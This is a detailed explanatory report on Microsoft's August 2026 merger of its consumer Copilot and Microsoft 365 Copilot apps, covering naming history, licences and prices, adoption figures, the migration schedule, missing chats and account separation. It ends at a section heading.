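# Microsoft's merger of its consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot apps, August 2026

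## The two Copilot apps before the merger

In mid-August 2026 Microsoft began replacing two AI assistant apps with a single app named Microsoft Copilot. The app came first to phones and the web, with the general release for Windows and Mac computers to follow in mid-September, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*. People can use the merged app with a personal account, a work or school account, or both, and Microsoft says data does not flow between the two kinds of account.

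Copilot is Microsoft's brand for assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Before the merger, two general-purpose apps used the name. The consumer app, Microsoft Copilot, was a chatbot for everyday questions, writing help and making images. The business app, Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined a chatbot with the user's files and a launcher for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other Office programs. Microsoft built it mainly for organisations, though individuals could also use it.

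A personal account is a Microsoft account owned by an individual. It is usually tied to a private email address and also gives access to services such as Xbox and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. A work account comes from an employer, school or university, which controls it through Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Each organisation has its own area in Microsoft's cloud, called a tenant, which holds its accounts, data and rules. In the merged app, people can also sign in to the personal side with an Apple or Google account.

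### From Bing Chat to the consumer app

The consumer app began as Bing Chat, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine that launched in preview in February 2023. That July, *Furthering our AI ambitions* (Mehdi and Spataro, 2023) announced Bing Chat Enterprise, a version for organisations. Microsoft renamed both Microsoft Copilot on 15 November 2023. A standalone app for Android and iPhone followed in December, so phone users no longer needed the Bing app to reach the chatbot (McKay, *Microsoft Launches Dedicated Copilot App for Android and iOS*).

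For a while, home and work users shared one Copilot. Employees with an eligible work account could sign in at copilot.microsoft.com, the same address consumers used, and get extra protection at no extra cost. Microsoft promised not to save their prompts or the chatbot's answers, or to train the underlying model on them.

Microsoft ended this arrangement in stages during the autumn of 2024. From mid-September it redirected people who signed in on the web with a work account to a separate, ad-free version. On Windows it sent them to the Microsoft 365 app, the forerunner of the business app, as Microsoft told administrators in *Changes coming to the Copilot experience for Windows* (2024). In December it closed the Windows Copilot app to work accounts, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024), a research firm that follows the company.

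Earlier in 2024 Microsoft had introduced a dedicated Copilot key for new Windows 11 PCs, and in offices the key now opened an app that employees could not sign in to. Microsoft advised organisations to uninstall the app and remap the key, according to the Thurrott article *Microsoft Tells Business to Uninstall Copilot, Remap the Copilot Key*. The consumer app had been strictly personal for less than two years when Microsoft merged it with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in 2026.

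### From Office to the business app

The business app has older origins than the consumer one. Office Watch, a newsletter for Office users, traces it to an "Office app" from about 2020 for Windows 10, Apple and Android devices. That app put Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files in one place and had no chatbot.

Microsoft then dropped the Office name. The website Office.com became Microsoft 365 in November 2022, and the Windows and mobile apps followed on 18 January 2023, according to HANDS ON tek's *Windows and mobile app changes from Office to Microsoft 365*. The new name applied to everyone who used the app, whether for work, school or personal use.

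The next renaming caused most of the later confusion. In December 2024, Microsoft (2024) told administrators that in January the Microsoft 365 app would become Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the work version of Microsoft Copilot would become Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and move inside that app. According to Microsoft, the new names began to appear on 15 January 2025. "Microsoft 365 Copilot" was already the name of a paid licence, so the name now referred to both a product that organisations bought and an app that anyone could download.

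Even people who follow the industry lost track of the name changes. PC Gamer's *In a truly galaxy-brained rebrand, Microsoft Office is now the Microsoft 365* treated the change as new. After hearing from Microsoft's press office, the magazine added a correction saying that it dated from January 2025. The headline also overstated the change, because Microsoft had renamed the app that opens Word and Excel, not the two programs themselves.

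Microsoft redesigned the business app once more before the merger. Between late May and July 2026, it gave the app a simpler layout centred on chat, starting with members of Frontier, its early-access programme for Copilot features (Microsoft, 2026). The redesign also replaced separate "work" and "web" controls with one switch, Work IQ. When the switch is on, as it is by default, Copilot answers from both the organisation's data and the web; otherwise it uses only the web.

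### The app, the chat service and the licence

Three products in the business line had almost the same name. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app was free to download, but having it did not entitle anyone to an AI assistant. Copilot Chat was the basic chat service inside the app. The Microsoft 365 Copilot licence was an add-on that an organisation bought for a particular employee, and each licence is called a paid seat.

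Organisations with a qualifying Microsoft 365 plan get Copilot Chat at no extra cost. Qualifying plans range from E3 and E5, which are for large companies, to Teams Essentials, but US government cloud customers and students under 18 are not eligible. A paid seat costs $30 per user per month on a yearly contract, according to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. Smaller firms can buy a version called Copilot Business, which Microsoft kept at $21 when it raised some other prices in July 2026.

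A paid seat mainly adds access to the organisation's own information. With Copilot Chat alone, an employee who wants to know what colleagues decided about a budget last week has to find the minutes and upload them. With a paid seat, Copilot can search the meetings, emails, chats and files that the employee's account can already open, according to Microsoft's April 2026 comparison of the two. The seat also includes fuller use of Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams, and agents such as Researcher and Analyst, which carry out longer tasks.

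Employees could check their status from a label under their name in the app, but the labels were not self-explanatory. According to Microsoft's *What Copilot license do I have*, "M365 Copilot (Premium)" means the person has a paid seat. "M365 Copilot (Basic)" means the person has no paid seat but can use Copilot Chat within limits in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. "Copilot Chat (Basic)" means the person has no paid seat and cannot use Copilot in those four programs.

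"Premium" also has a separate meaning in Microsoft's plans for individuals. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its two main consumer plans, Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, and raised their US prices by $3 a month, the first increase since the plans began (Microsoft, 2025). Existing subscribers who did not want Copilot could switch to a plan without it. That October Microsoft introduced Microsoft 365 Premium, which combined the Family plan with Copilot Pro, an earlier AI subscription, for $19.99 a month (Microsoft, 2025). It then stopped selling Copilot Pro. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every individual* lists a more expensive plan, Microsoft 365 Pro, at $99.99 a month.

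### Who could use which app

The table below covers the first half of 2026. The access details come mainly from a guide Microsoft updated that April, and the prices are US list prices.

| App and account | Price | What Copilot could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, personal account (sign-in optional for basic chat) | Free; higher limits with a Microsoft 365 subscription | Chiefly the web, plus files the user uploaded |
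| Business app, personal account, no subscription | Free | Nothing: the user could open and edit files, but had no Copilot Chat |
| Business app, personal account, with a subscription | Personal $9.99, Family $12.99 or Premium $19.99 a month | The web in chat; the subscriber's own documents, email and calendar through Copilot in the Office programs |
| Business app, work account, eligible Microsoft 365 plan | No extra charge | The web, plus files the user uploaded |
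| Business app, work account, paid seat | $30 per user per month on top of the plan ($21 for smaller firms) | The web, plus the work emails, meetings, chats and files that the account could open |

Two of the four business-app rows belong to personal accounts, so describing the merger as joining a home app to a work app is misleading. Microsoft's download page described the business app as a productivity app "for work and home". In *What's new in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app*, Microsoft product marketer Svensson (2025) contrasted an app for "work and life" with an "AI companion for everyday life". The distinction was between producing documents and having a conversation, and many people do both at home.

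The business app did give personal accounts lower priority, however. Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 app for Windows 11* (2025) reported in February that, after the January 2025 renaming, people who opened the app's Copilot tab with a personal account found only a notice that Copilot Chat was "coming soon" for Personal and Family subscribers. Those subscribers got the chat in April. Two who commented under Svensson's post called it useless because it could not take attachments or read their files and calendars. One described it as another copy of the consumer chatbot with fewer features. People without a subscription could not use chat in the app until the merger, when Microsoft opened it to every personal account.

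Microsoft's rules for Family plans were also confusing. On the download page, Microsoft limited Copilot Chat in the business app to the plan's primary account holder. In its April 2026 guide, Microsoft said people sharing someone else's plan could use the chat on the web, and that only the other AI features, such as Copilot in the desktop programs, were reserved for the subscription's owner.

Subscribers might also have to switch between the apps to use everything in a single plan. When Premium launched in October 2025, Microsoft put the Researcher and Analyst agents in the business app, but Deep Research and Podcasts in the consumer app. A subscriber who wanted a long researched answer could use Researcher in one app or Deep Research in the other.

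Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Which Copilot for your organization*, accepted the consumer app for work tasks that were not sensitive, but warned against ever entering confidential information. Microsoft also allowed individual subscribers to use their own Copilot on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that their employer stored online, unless the employer's administrators switched this off. What Copilot could read depended on the user's account and licence.

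### The 2025 change of web address

Microsoft had already tried to simplify how employees without a paid seat reached Copilot Chat. Until September 2025, they used it at m365.cloud.microsoft if chat was pinned to the business app's navigation menu, and on a separate page at copilot.cloud.microsoft if it was not.

In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that the two entry points had "created customer confusion" and that it would keep only the m365 address. Redirects began in mid-September, and Microsoft planned to retire copilot.cloud.microsoft at the end of that month. Old bookmarks still worked because they redirected to the m365 address. If chat wasn't already pinned, it appeared in the menu when people arrived by a direct link and disappeared when they moved to another part of the app, unless they pinned it. Nothing changed for people with paid seats.

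Microsoft used 301 redirects for this, the standard web signal for a permanent move. About a year later, as part of the merger, it made copilot.cloud.microsoft the single address and began sending people in the opposite direction. Microsoft said both changes were meant to make things simpler. The 2025 choice made sense while Microsoft was gathering its work tools under the Microsoft 365 name, but no longer did once the company decided to call the app just Copilot.

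### Automatic installation on Windows

The second episode drew more complaints. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would automatically install the business app on Windows computers that already had the Microsoft 365 desktop programs. A new icon would appear in the Start menu unless an administrator opted out.

Microsoft first planned to start installing the app in early October 2025 and finish by mid-November, then moved both dates into December. By 16 March 2026 it had suspended the installations, leaving existing copies in place. On 15 June it announced that installations would resume that month and finish in July.

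Microsoft attributed the pause to a technical issue. Techzine's *Microsoft resumes automatic rollout of Copilot on PCs* adds that many administrators objected to software being installed on company machines without their explicit permission. Whether or not the objections contributed to the pause, the installations resumed with the same default.

Microsoft exempted customers in the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from the automatic installation. According to tbreak, a technology news site, the exemption depended on where an organisation's tenant was based, and organisations there could still install the app themselves. Computers were also exempt if they were on the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, the slowest of Microsoft's update schedules for Office programs, or had a version of the programs older than 2511. Any other organisation that took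 no action got the app. Microsoft scheduled the last of these installations for July 2026, about two months before the general release of the merged app on Windows.

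## Why Microsoft decided to merge the apps

Microsoft merged the teams behind its two Copilot apps five months before it began merging the apps. Its public reason for both steps was simplicity. An internal memo and outside usage estimates point to low use of the consumer app as another reason.

### The March 2026 reorganisation

Until March 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, ran the consumer side of Copilot, and a separate group ran the business side. On 17 March, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put both under Jacob Andreou, who had led product at the social media company Snap and joined Microsoft in 2025. Nadella and Suleyman each explained the change to employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

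Nadella wanted to turn "a collection of great products" into one integrated system that would be simpler for customers. Suleyman wrote that he had been working for some time on a strategy to unify the home and work sides. Neither mentioned merging the apps themselves. Andreou took charge of design, product, growth and engineering for both home and work users. Three other executives took over the Microsoft 365 apps and the technical platform Copilot runs on, and Suleyman moved to building AI models.

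Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) described the aim as a better assistant that more people would use. Microsoft at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026).

The technology writer M.G. Siegler took Suleyman's move as an admission that his attempts to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had failed. Suleyman presented it as a chance to concentrate on models, and the timing gives that account some support. Kahn (2026) reports in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* that a new agreement with OpenAI had lifted a contractual limit on the size of the models Microsoft could train. But Kahn also reports that a year after Suleyman took over, the consumer chatbot still had about 20 million weekly users.

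### From press reports to a public plan

Two Microsoft executives criticised the old arrangement in Kahn's article, which Fortune published on 21 May. Judson Althoff, who runs the commercial business, acknowledged that calling both the consumer and business products Copilot had been confusing. Charles Lamanna, one of the executives Nadella had put in charge of the Copilot platform, wanted "one backend, one brain" for home and work.

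Eight days later, Fortune's *Microsoft is building a super app* (Herrera, 2026) reported plans for a single app, citing two unnamed sources. The app would combine Copilot's chat with the GitHub Copilot coding assistant, a new kind of agent called Autopilot, and Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks. The sources said customers disliked moving between Copilot tools. They also described a possible way to switch between personal and work accounts, and an internal slogan, "Delivering one Copilot". Microsoft declined to comment.

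In early June, Nadella said at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, that a Copilot "super app" would arrive that summer (Fortune, 2026).

In early July Andreou sent staff a memo. The Information, which saw a copy, reported that Microsoft would merge the consumer and business apps, cut unwanted features, and charge extra for the coding tools and new agents. The merger and cuts were meant to "earn and respect the right to exist in our customers' lives", in the wording GeekWire quotes.

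Andreou also wrote that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", including Podcasts and Copilot Labs, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. He wanted Copilot to focus on "real work", whereas Suleyman had also tried to give it a personality. What Andreou wrote was much blunter than anything Microsoft told customers, but the public saw only extracts chosen by journalists.

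According to Microsoft's transcript (2026) of the 29 July earnings call, Nadella said the company would combine chat, Cowork, Autopilots and coding in one app for consumers and businesses "this quarter" (by the end of September). He presented the app as the next stage in Copilot's development and did not mention confused customers or weak consumer use.

Microsoft announced the merger of the two existing apps on 13 August. GeekWire describes it as groundwork for the super app rather than its launch. On its support page, Microsoft promised users "a simpler, more cohesive experience". In a notice to administrators the same day, Microsoft (2026) said that its other Microsoft 365 apps already served personal and work accounts together.

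Microsoft had made a similar merger before with Teams, its meeting and messaging service. Windows 11 launched with a separate Teams app for consumers, which Microsoft later merged with the business app, according to Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Confirms Copilot “Super App” is Coming Soon*.

### How many customers paid for Copilot

During 2026 the press gave three figures for the share of Microsoft 365 business users with a paid Copilot seat: 3.3%, under 4.5% and about 7%. All three can be correct, because each is a count of paid seats from a different date divided by the same 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats.

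| Date of Microsoft's seat count | Paid Copilot seats | Divided by 450 million | Share as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | 3.33% | 3.3% |
| 29 April 2026 | Over 20 million | 4.44% | Under 4.5% |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.67% | About 7% |

The January count and the total of "over 450 million" come from Microsoft's earnings call transcript (Microsoft, 2026). Foley (2026) calculated the 3.33% the next day in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. Microsoft (2026) gave the April count on its next call, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* shows the division behind "fewer than 4.5%". The 7% appears in Foley's *Microsoft* (2026), published the day after the July call.

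The 7% estimate is uncertain because it uses Microsoft's January total of 450 million commercial seats. In April and July, Microsoft said only that commercial seats had grown 6% in a year. If they kept growing at that rate after January, there were about 463 million by July, and the paying share was closer to 6.5% than 7%. That difference is small compared with the growth in paid seats, which doubled in six months, rising by about 5 million between January and April and about 10 million between April and July.

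Some reports misreported the figures. TechRadar, citing The Register, presented the 3.3% as a share of Copilot Chat users, but it is a share of all 450 million commercial seats, whether or not their holders use Copilot Chat. Fortune wrote of 450 million "customers", but one customer can hold many seats. The consulting firm Accenture has more than 740,000 for Copilot alone. *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (Law, 2026) dates the 15 million to April instead of January, which makes the growth look twice as fast as it was.

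Fortune printed the 4.5% figure in May, and anyone could calculate it from Microsoft's published numbers. But IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes the figure to Andreou's July memo and calls it previously undisclosed.

### Paid seats and active users

A paid seat counts towards the 30 million even if the employee who holds it never opens Copilot. The count leaves out many people who use Copilot, including those with only Copilot Chat and those who get Copilot through a home subscription. Microsoft said in January that there were "multiples more" users with only Copilot Chat than paid seats, without giving a number.

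Digital Trends cites unnamed surveys of businesses in which 20% to 30% of paid seats were used weekly. With April's 20 million paid seats, that would be 4 to 6 million weekly users, or about 1% of all commercial Microsoft 365 seats. The estimate is hard to judge without the surveys' names or methods. IDM also attributes this range to Andreou's memo, which makes it look like an internal Microsoft figure.

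Microsoft's account was far more favourable. On the July call, Nadella said average weekly engagement with Microsoft 365 Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, and conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. He also said customers now reached "high usage" within days of deployment, down from months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month.

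These figures do not include the number of active users. Nadella did not say how many customers had reached the 80% level, or whether the engagement average included people who had a seat but never used it. An average of active users only could match Outlook's even if most seats were idle. Law points out that Microsoft had also changed its measure, since in January Nadella had talked about daily users of the consumer app, a different product.

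Seat counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Many customers get 20% to 40% off the list price of $30 a month, according to Foley's July article, so they pay $18 to $24. Discounts may account for some of the growth in seats.

### How many people used the consumer app

Microsoft does not disclose how many people use consumer Copilot. GeekWire reported that Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated 38.5 million monthly users in July 2026, just under 4% of ChatGPT's total of about 1 billion.

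The gap in daily use was wider. Sensor Tower estimated that in February Copilot had 6 million daily users, Gemini had 82 million and ChatGPT had 440 million, about 73 times as many as Copilot. Anthropic's Claude also passed Copilot in March, reaching 9 million, according to figures quoted by Siegler.

In January, Nadella told investors that daily users of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year. That is consistent with Sensor Tower's estimate of 6 million if the app had about 2 million daily users a year earlier.

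Any growth seems to have reversed in the United States. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), by Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, estimates that consumer Copilot's daily users on American phones fell 84% from March to July, from 1.1 million to 181,000. This estimate covers only the mobile app in one country, so it can't be compared directly with Sensor Tower's monthly total.

The fall also came too late to have prompted the March reorganisation. It may have strengthened the case for the cuts Andreou announced in July, or it may have happened partly because Microsoft lost interest in the consumer app after the teams merged.

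### How well the evidence supports each reason

Customer confusion is the best-documented reason for the merger. Althoff admitted that customers were confused, Nadella promised a simpler product, and Microsoft had spent years giving similar names to different things. But the confusion was long-standing, since Microsoft had let the business app and a paid licence share a name for 19 months. The merger also keeps the differences between licences. Althoff told Kahn that Microsoft had wrongly rewarded its sales staff for promoting both the basic and the paid versions of business Copilot, a problem that didn't involve the consumer app.

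Microsoft may also have merged the apps to reduce duplicated work. The Jefferies analyst Brent Thill said Microsoft wasted time by keeping separate consumer and business AI divisions (Herrera, 2026, *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to fix Microsoft’s Copilot*).

Andreou's evidence for the combined team is weaker. He pointed Kahn to Copilot Tasks for consumers and Copilot Cowork for businesses, both of which staff had built in a matter of weeks. But Nadella had already listed both as recent announcements in his message of 17 March, the day he combined the teams. They are better evidence of the old duplication, since Microsoft had made separate agents for home users and offices.

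Weak consumer use best explains why consumers had to adapt more than business users. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that most of the changes fell on consumers, while business users mainly got a new name, icon and web address. One would expect this if Microsoft was moving a struggling product onto the foundations of a growing one. Andreou's remarks about cutting what wasn't working fit this reading. Microsoft still kept basic chat free and extended it to more personal accounts, so it was not abandoning consumers.

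Microsoft hurried because of competition. Andreou told Herrera that the market was one of the most competitive in 20 years and that planning six to twelve months ahead no longer really worked. In January, Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an agent that can operate Excel and PowerPoint, and OpenAI was also combining its tools. Investors were also uneasy, and Microsoft's share price fell 34% between late October 2025 and late March 2026.

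But Microsoft could have competed with these companies by adding coding and agents to the business app alone. The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026) warns that combining consumer and business tools could add to users' weariness with Copilot. One reason to combine them anyway, according to GeekWire, is that many people already use the same assistant at home and at work.

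The merger also gave Microsoft a chance to sell more subscriptions. On its support page, Microsoft tells free users who reach a limit that they can wait or upgrade, and recommends a Microsoft 365 plan for heavier use. Microsoft had nearly 95 million consumer subscribers in April. Revenue from them grew 24% in the quarter to June, but the company expected growth to slow to around 15% as the effect of the previous year's price rise wore off.

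New subscribers would help make up the difference, though no executive publicly gave this as a reason for the merger. The merger was less obviously needed for business sales, because Microsoft sold its 10 million extra seats between April and July, while the apps were still separate.

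## How users, chats and files were moved

Microsoft moved people to the merged app in stages and had not finished by early December 2026. The move involved more for consumer-app users, whose chats and files had to be transferred to another app.

### The schedule

Microsoft gave most of the dates in its 13 August notice to administrators. According to GeekWire, a small group of Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows, was to move first, that same week.

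| Planned start | Step |
|---|---|
| Week of 13 August | A small group of Windows Insiders |
| Mid-August | Phone apps and the web, worldwide |
| 18 August | Personal accounts from the consumer app, in batches |
| 18 August | Administrators' test of the new Windows and Mac apps |
| Late August, later changed to early September | Redirect from the old business web address |
| Mid-September | Windows and Mac apps, worldwide |
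| Late September, later changed to early November | Redirect for the remaining organisations |

The phone and web release and the administrators' test began on time. The Windows and Mac release was planned for mid-September, but it is harder to tell whether Microsoft kept to that date because its notices give only the plan. In an undated post on Microsoft Tech Community's *copilot chat* forum, a Windows 10 user complained that chats from July to September had vanished after a recent update to the Copilot app, so the merged app had probably reached home PCs by the autumn.

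Consumer accounts took much longer. Microsoft says in *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* that accounts update in batches rather than on a single date, so two people in the same household could have different versions of Copilot. Some users of Microsoft's Edge browser were still waiting in late October.

By 4 December, Microsoft was requiring people with personal accounts to sign in to the updated app by 31 December 2026 to keep their old chats, according to Xcelcor's *Old Copilot chats must move by December 31* (2026). Xcelcor is a small security-advice site that uses AI to help write its articles, but it links to Microsoft's support page and reproduces a screenshot of it from 4 December. Microsoft's notices don't include the number of accounts that had moved or were still waiting.

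Copilot on Samsung and LG televisions was not part of the move. Microsoft ended it on 1 December.

### The new web address

Employees who used Copilot in a browser got a new address, copilot.cloud.microsoft, in place of m365.cloud.microsoft. Microsoft first planned to start redirecting them in late August, according to the timeline in futurework.blog's *Microsoft Copilot app* (2026). On 21 August it postponed the start to early September, saying this would give customers time to take any action they needed. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* reported that the new address already worked, but that the redirect due in late August had not happened.

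Customers had to check their network filters. Many organisations limit the web addresses that staff can reach, and Microsoft (2026) warned on 27 August that some of these limits could cut people off from Copilot. Both Copilot addresses belong to the domain cloud.microsoft, so organisations that allowed the whole domain, as Microsoft recommends, had nothing to change.

Employees risked losing Copilot in the browser, in the desktop app and in Edge if their organisation allowed only selected web addresses or had deliberately blocked copilot.cloud.microsoft, for example to stop staff signing in with personal accounts. Microsoft asked organisations that found such a block to contact it before 10 September, and suggested a narrower way to control personal sign-ins.

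Microsoft then split the redirect according to whether an organisation's network could reach the new address. Organisations whose networks could reach it were due to switch in early September, and the rest later. The notice, last revised on 8 October, gives the later date as October in its introduction but early November in its schedule. Microsoft probably added the November date later and forgot to update the introduction. If so, the last organisations were due to switch more than a month after the late-September date in the original plan.

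### What each group of users had to do

On its support page, Microsoft sorts users into four groups, according to which app they had and which kind of account they used.

People who used only the consumer app had the most to do. On a computer or in a browser, Microsoft moved them to the new version and guided them through the change. On a phone, they had to download the updated app to keep using Copilot. They then had to sign in with the same account as before, which for some meant choosing the Google or Apple option.

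In the merged app, users could open Word, Excel and Outlook and connect their email, calendar and cloud storage for Copilot to use in its answers. Some features had new names, such as Projects, which became Notebooks, according to Xcelcor.

People who used the business app with a personal account saw small menu changes and a new icon. Their phones might install the update automatically, though some people had to request it. Those without a subscription also gained Copilot Chat, with no change to their accounts.

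The different phone instructions suggest that the merged app is technically the old business app under a new name. Business-app users received an update, but consumer-app users had to download a different app. Microsoft also told administrators that the business app's application ID would stay the same, so existing policies would still work.

For people who had used both apps with a personal account, Microsoft combined the chats from both in the merged app, but only those under personal accounts. Microsoft gave no special phone instructions for this group, so the download requirement presumably applied to anyone who had been using the consumer app on a phone.

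Employees who used the business app with a work account got the new name and icon, small interface changes and, in a browser, the new address. They didn't have to install or move anything themselves.

The merger also created work for administrators. Futurework.blog pointed out that every training slide, screenshot and intranet page showing the old name or icon was now slightly out of date. Some organisations also had to reset a privacy filter in Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen so that people can search their past activity. If an organisation had set Recall to exclude the old consumer app, that filter did not carry over to the merged app. Until an administrator set it again, Recall could save pictures of Copilot conversations the organisation had meant to exclude.

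### Where chats, images and files went

Chats, images and most other content from the consumer app moved into the merged app. Spoken conversations moved too, because Copilot saved them in the chat history. Microsoft applied different rules to content from the features it was withdrawing, such as Group Chat and Podcasts.

Files that people had shared with Copilot, and files it had generated for them, went to OneDrive instead of the app. Microsoft lists images among the content that moves to the app, but doesn't say whether an image made by Copilot counts as a generated file and goes to OneDrive.

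Microsoft does not explain on its support page why it chose OneDrive. The choice fits the design of the merged app, which opens Office documents and can use a person's cloud storage as a source. Once a file is in OneDrive, its owner can also open it without Copilot.

However, Copilot files now take up space in the owner's OneDrive. People who run out must delete files or pay for more space, which Microsoft offers with a Microsoft 365 subscription. Office Watch calls this a "storage grab". Microsoft does stand to gain if full storage pushes people to subscribe, but someone who had uploaded only a few short documents would hardly notice.

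It is also unclear what happened to Copilot's memory, the details it keeps about a person between conversations. Xcelcor found that, in its help pages, Microsoft ruled out moving memories saved by Copilot Tasks but did not mention general memory. Copilot could therefore keep a person's chats but lose details such as their vegetarian diet.

The December deadline changed what people had to do to keep their chats. In August Microsoft had said that users did not need to prepare, because most updates would happen automatically. That was still more or less true for people who opened Copilot every week, since signing in with the old account was enough to start the move. But people who had not used it since the summer could miss the deadline without hearing about it.

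Microsoft says it cannot move content after 31 December. According to the website Xcelcor, Microsoft does not say whether or when it will delete the chats left behind. Xcelcor also found no instructions for exporting a chat history, and advised people to copy anything important into a document. Users could delete all their old chats from the Copilot privacy page of their Microsoft account.

### The rebuilt desktop app

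Microsoft also rebuilt the Windows and Mac apps using Chromium, the open-source software that Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge are based on. It told administrators only that the new design would "support future enhancements".

Office Watch concluded that the new app was in effect the Copilot web page in its own desktop window. This design makes it easier to offer the same features on the web, Windows and Mac, which would be useful for the planned super app, but it can use a lot of memory. Office Watch raised that concern by comparing the app with the new Outlook, which is also web-based, though it had no measurements for Copilot.

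From 18 August, administrators could test the rebuilt app on selected Windows and Mac computers. They could check that it installed properly and prepare support staff before the wider release, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Microsoft Copilot app*. Organisations in what Microsoft calls special cloud environments could not take part at first. Organisations that skipped this optional test would get the app in the normal release.

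Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer, described his own test in Topedia's *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users*. He first checked that Edge Update, which updates Microsoft's browser, was recent enough. He then downloaded a policy file from Microsoft and used it to let his computer replace the old app.

Edge Update did not start replacing Asböck's business app, which he had installed from the Microsoft Store. He asked Anthropic's Claude to read the update log, and it suggested that Edge Update manages only the apps it installed. Asböck removed the Store copy and ran the updater again, and the new app appeared a few hours later. This fits Claude's explanation, but the result comes from a single computer.

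The problem came from a change in how the app gets its updates. Microsoft says the old business app could update through the Store or with its own built-in updater. In the test, the new app relied on Edge Update, so organisations also had to let their computers reach the Edge Update addresses. Asböck's article covers only the test, so it does not show whether Store users had the same trouble in the general release.

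The new app looked so much like the old one that Asböck told readers to check the version number, which began with 152. The app restarted each time he switched between his work and personal accounts. Office Watch notes that people can keep several accounts open in separate browser windows, which may suit those who switch often.

### What went missing during the move

Microsoft warned on its support page that some features might be temporarily unavailable. One was Copilot Health, which some consumers could lose partway through the move. Microsoft told GeekWire that the feature would return. It planned to move the people who used Health most at a later stage, so that the feature would be ready for them. GeekWire had to correct its article after Microsoft revised its information about which features would be missing, so Microsoft's plans were evidently still changing in the week of the announcement.

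Microsoft also withdrew Ask Copilot, an optional replacement for the Windows 11 search box that could answer questions as well as find apps and files. Microsoft had begun testing the feature with consumers in October 2025 and with some business customers that December, according to its *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7522* (2025). The business test was for Windows Insiders in the United States with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

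On 18 August 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reported that updates to the two Copilot apps were removing Ask Copilot. Microsoft said it was temporarily disabling the feature to "update the new experience and incorporate your feedback", but didn't say what the feedback was. Consumers had lost Ask Copilot a few months earlier, when an update to their app ended support for it. The loss affected only people in the preview, and their computers automatically returned to the ordinary search box.

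In late October, the problem in Edge affected some users who were not testing anything. When they opened Copilot in the browser's sidebar, they saw a message that their Copilot was "migrating to the new experience". The message warned that this "may take a few days and require restarting Edge", and sent them to copilot.com in the meantime. Several Windows Central staff and some Reddit users saw it, according to the site's *Microsoft's Copilot migration can leave Edge Sidebar users without the AI assistant*.

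Microsoft promised that chats and settings would be back in the sidebar once the move was complete. It did not explain why the sidebar had to stop working until then, and its support pages did not mention the sidebar. Users could still reach Copilot on the web. Sean Endicott, who wrote the article, would have preferred Microsoft to finish the move in the background and then deliver the new version in an Edge update.

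Missing chats were potentially more serious. One person wrote on Microsoft Tech Community that all their old conversations disappeared when the new Copilot arrived, and that new ones kept vanishing unless they saved a direct link. The Windows 10 user who had lost three months of chats could not find them on the web or in a download of their account data.

According to Xcelcor, Microsoft says on its help pages that chats may be missing because the move is still in progress. It advises people to check that they are using the right account, restart the app and look for a link to their existing chats. That may explain some of the complaints, but the Windows 10 user had already checked the account. These individual posts don't show how common the problem was or whether Microsoft later restored the chats.

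Another forum user, who had kept a catalogue of links to shared Copilot conversations for research and reference, found that the links no longer worked. Even if Microsoft moved the conversations safely, anyone who had put such a link in a document or sent it to a colleague would have to find the chat and share it again.

A Microsoft 365 Premium subscriber reported that their earlier Copilot chats disappeared from Word on 16 or 17 October. The chats, including ones started in Word, were still in the Copilot app, so Microsoft had not deleted them. Office Watch had told readers that the merger would not affect Copilot inside the Office programs. The cause may have been a separate redesign of Copilot in Word.

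## How the merged app keeps personal and work accounts apart

In the merged app, personal and work accounts have separate sign-in systems, storage and legal terms. Microsoft promised in its August notice to administrators that data entered under one kind of account does not flow to the other. The promise covers only what Microsoft's systems do with data after it is entered, so it does not cover people entering data under the wrong account.

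### Switching between accounts

People sign in to personal accounts through Microsoft's consumer account system and to work accounts through Entra ID. Anyone with both can switch between them in the app's navigation pane.

When someone switches accounts, Copilot closes the current account completely and reloads with the other one, whereas Teams opens the second account in another window (Fowler, 2026, *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access*). Copilot therefore works with one account at a time, and each account has its own list of chats.

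The app separates chats by account, whatever their subject. If an employee asks for a dinner recipe under a work account, the chat is a work record. Before the merger, the two apps could also share chats under the same account. According to Microsoft's old privacy FAQ, chats someone had in the business app with a personal account also appeared as read-only in the consumer app.

### Where a prompt and its answer go

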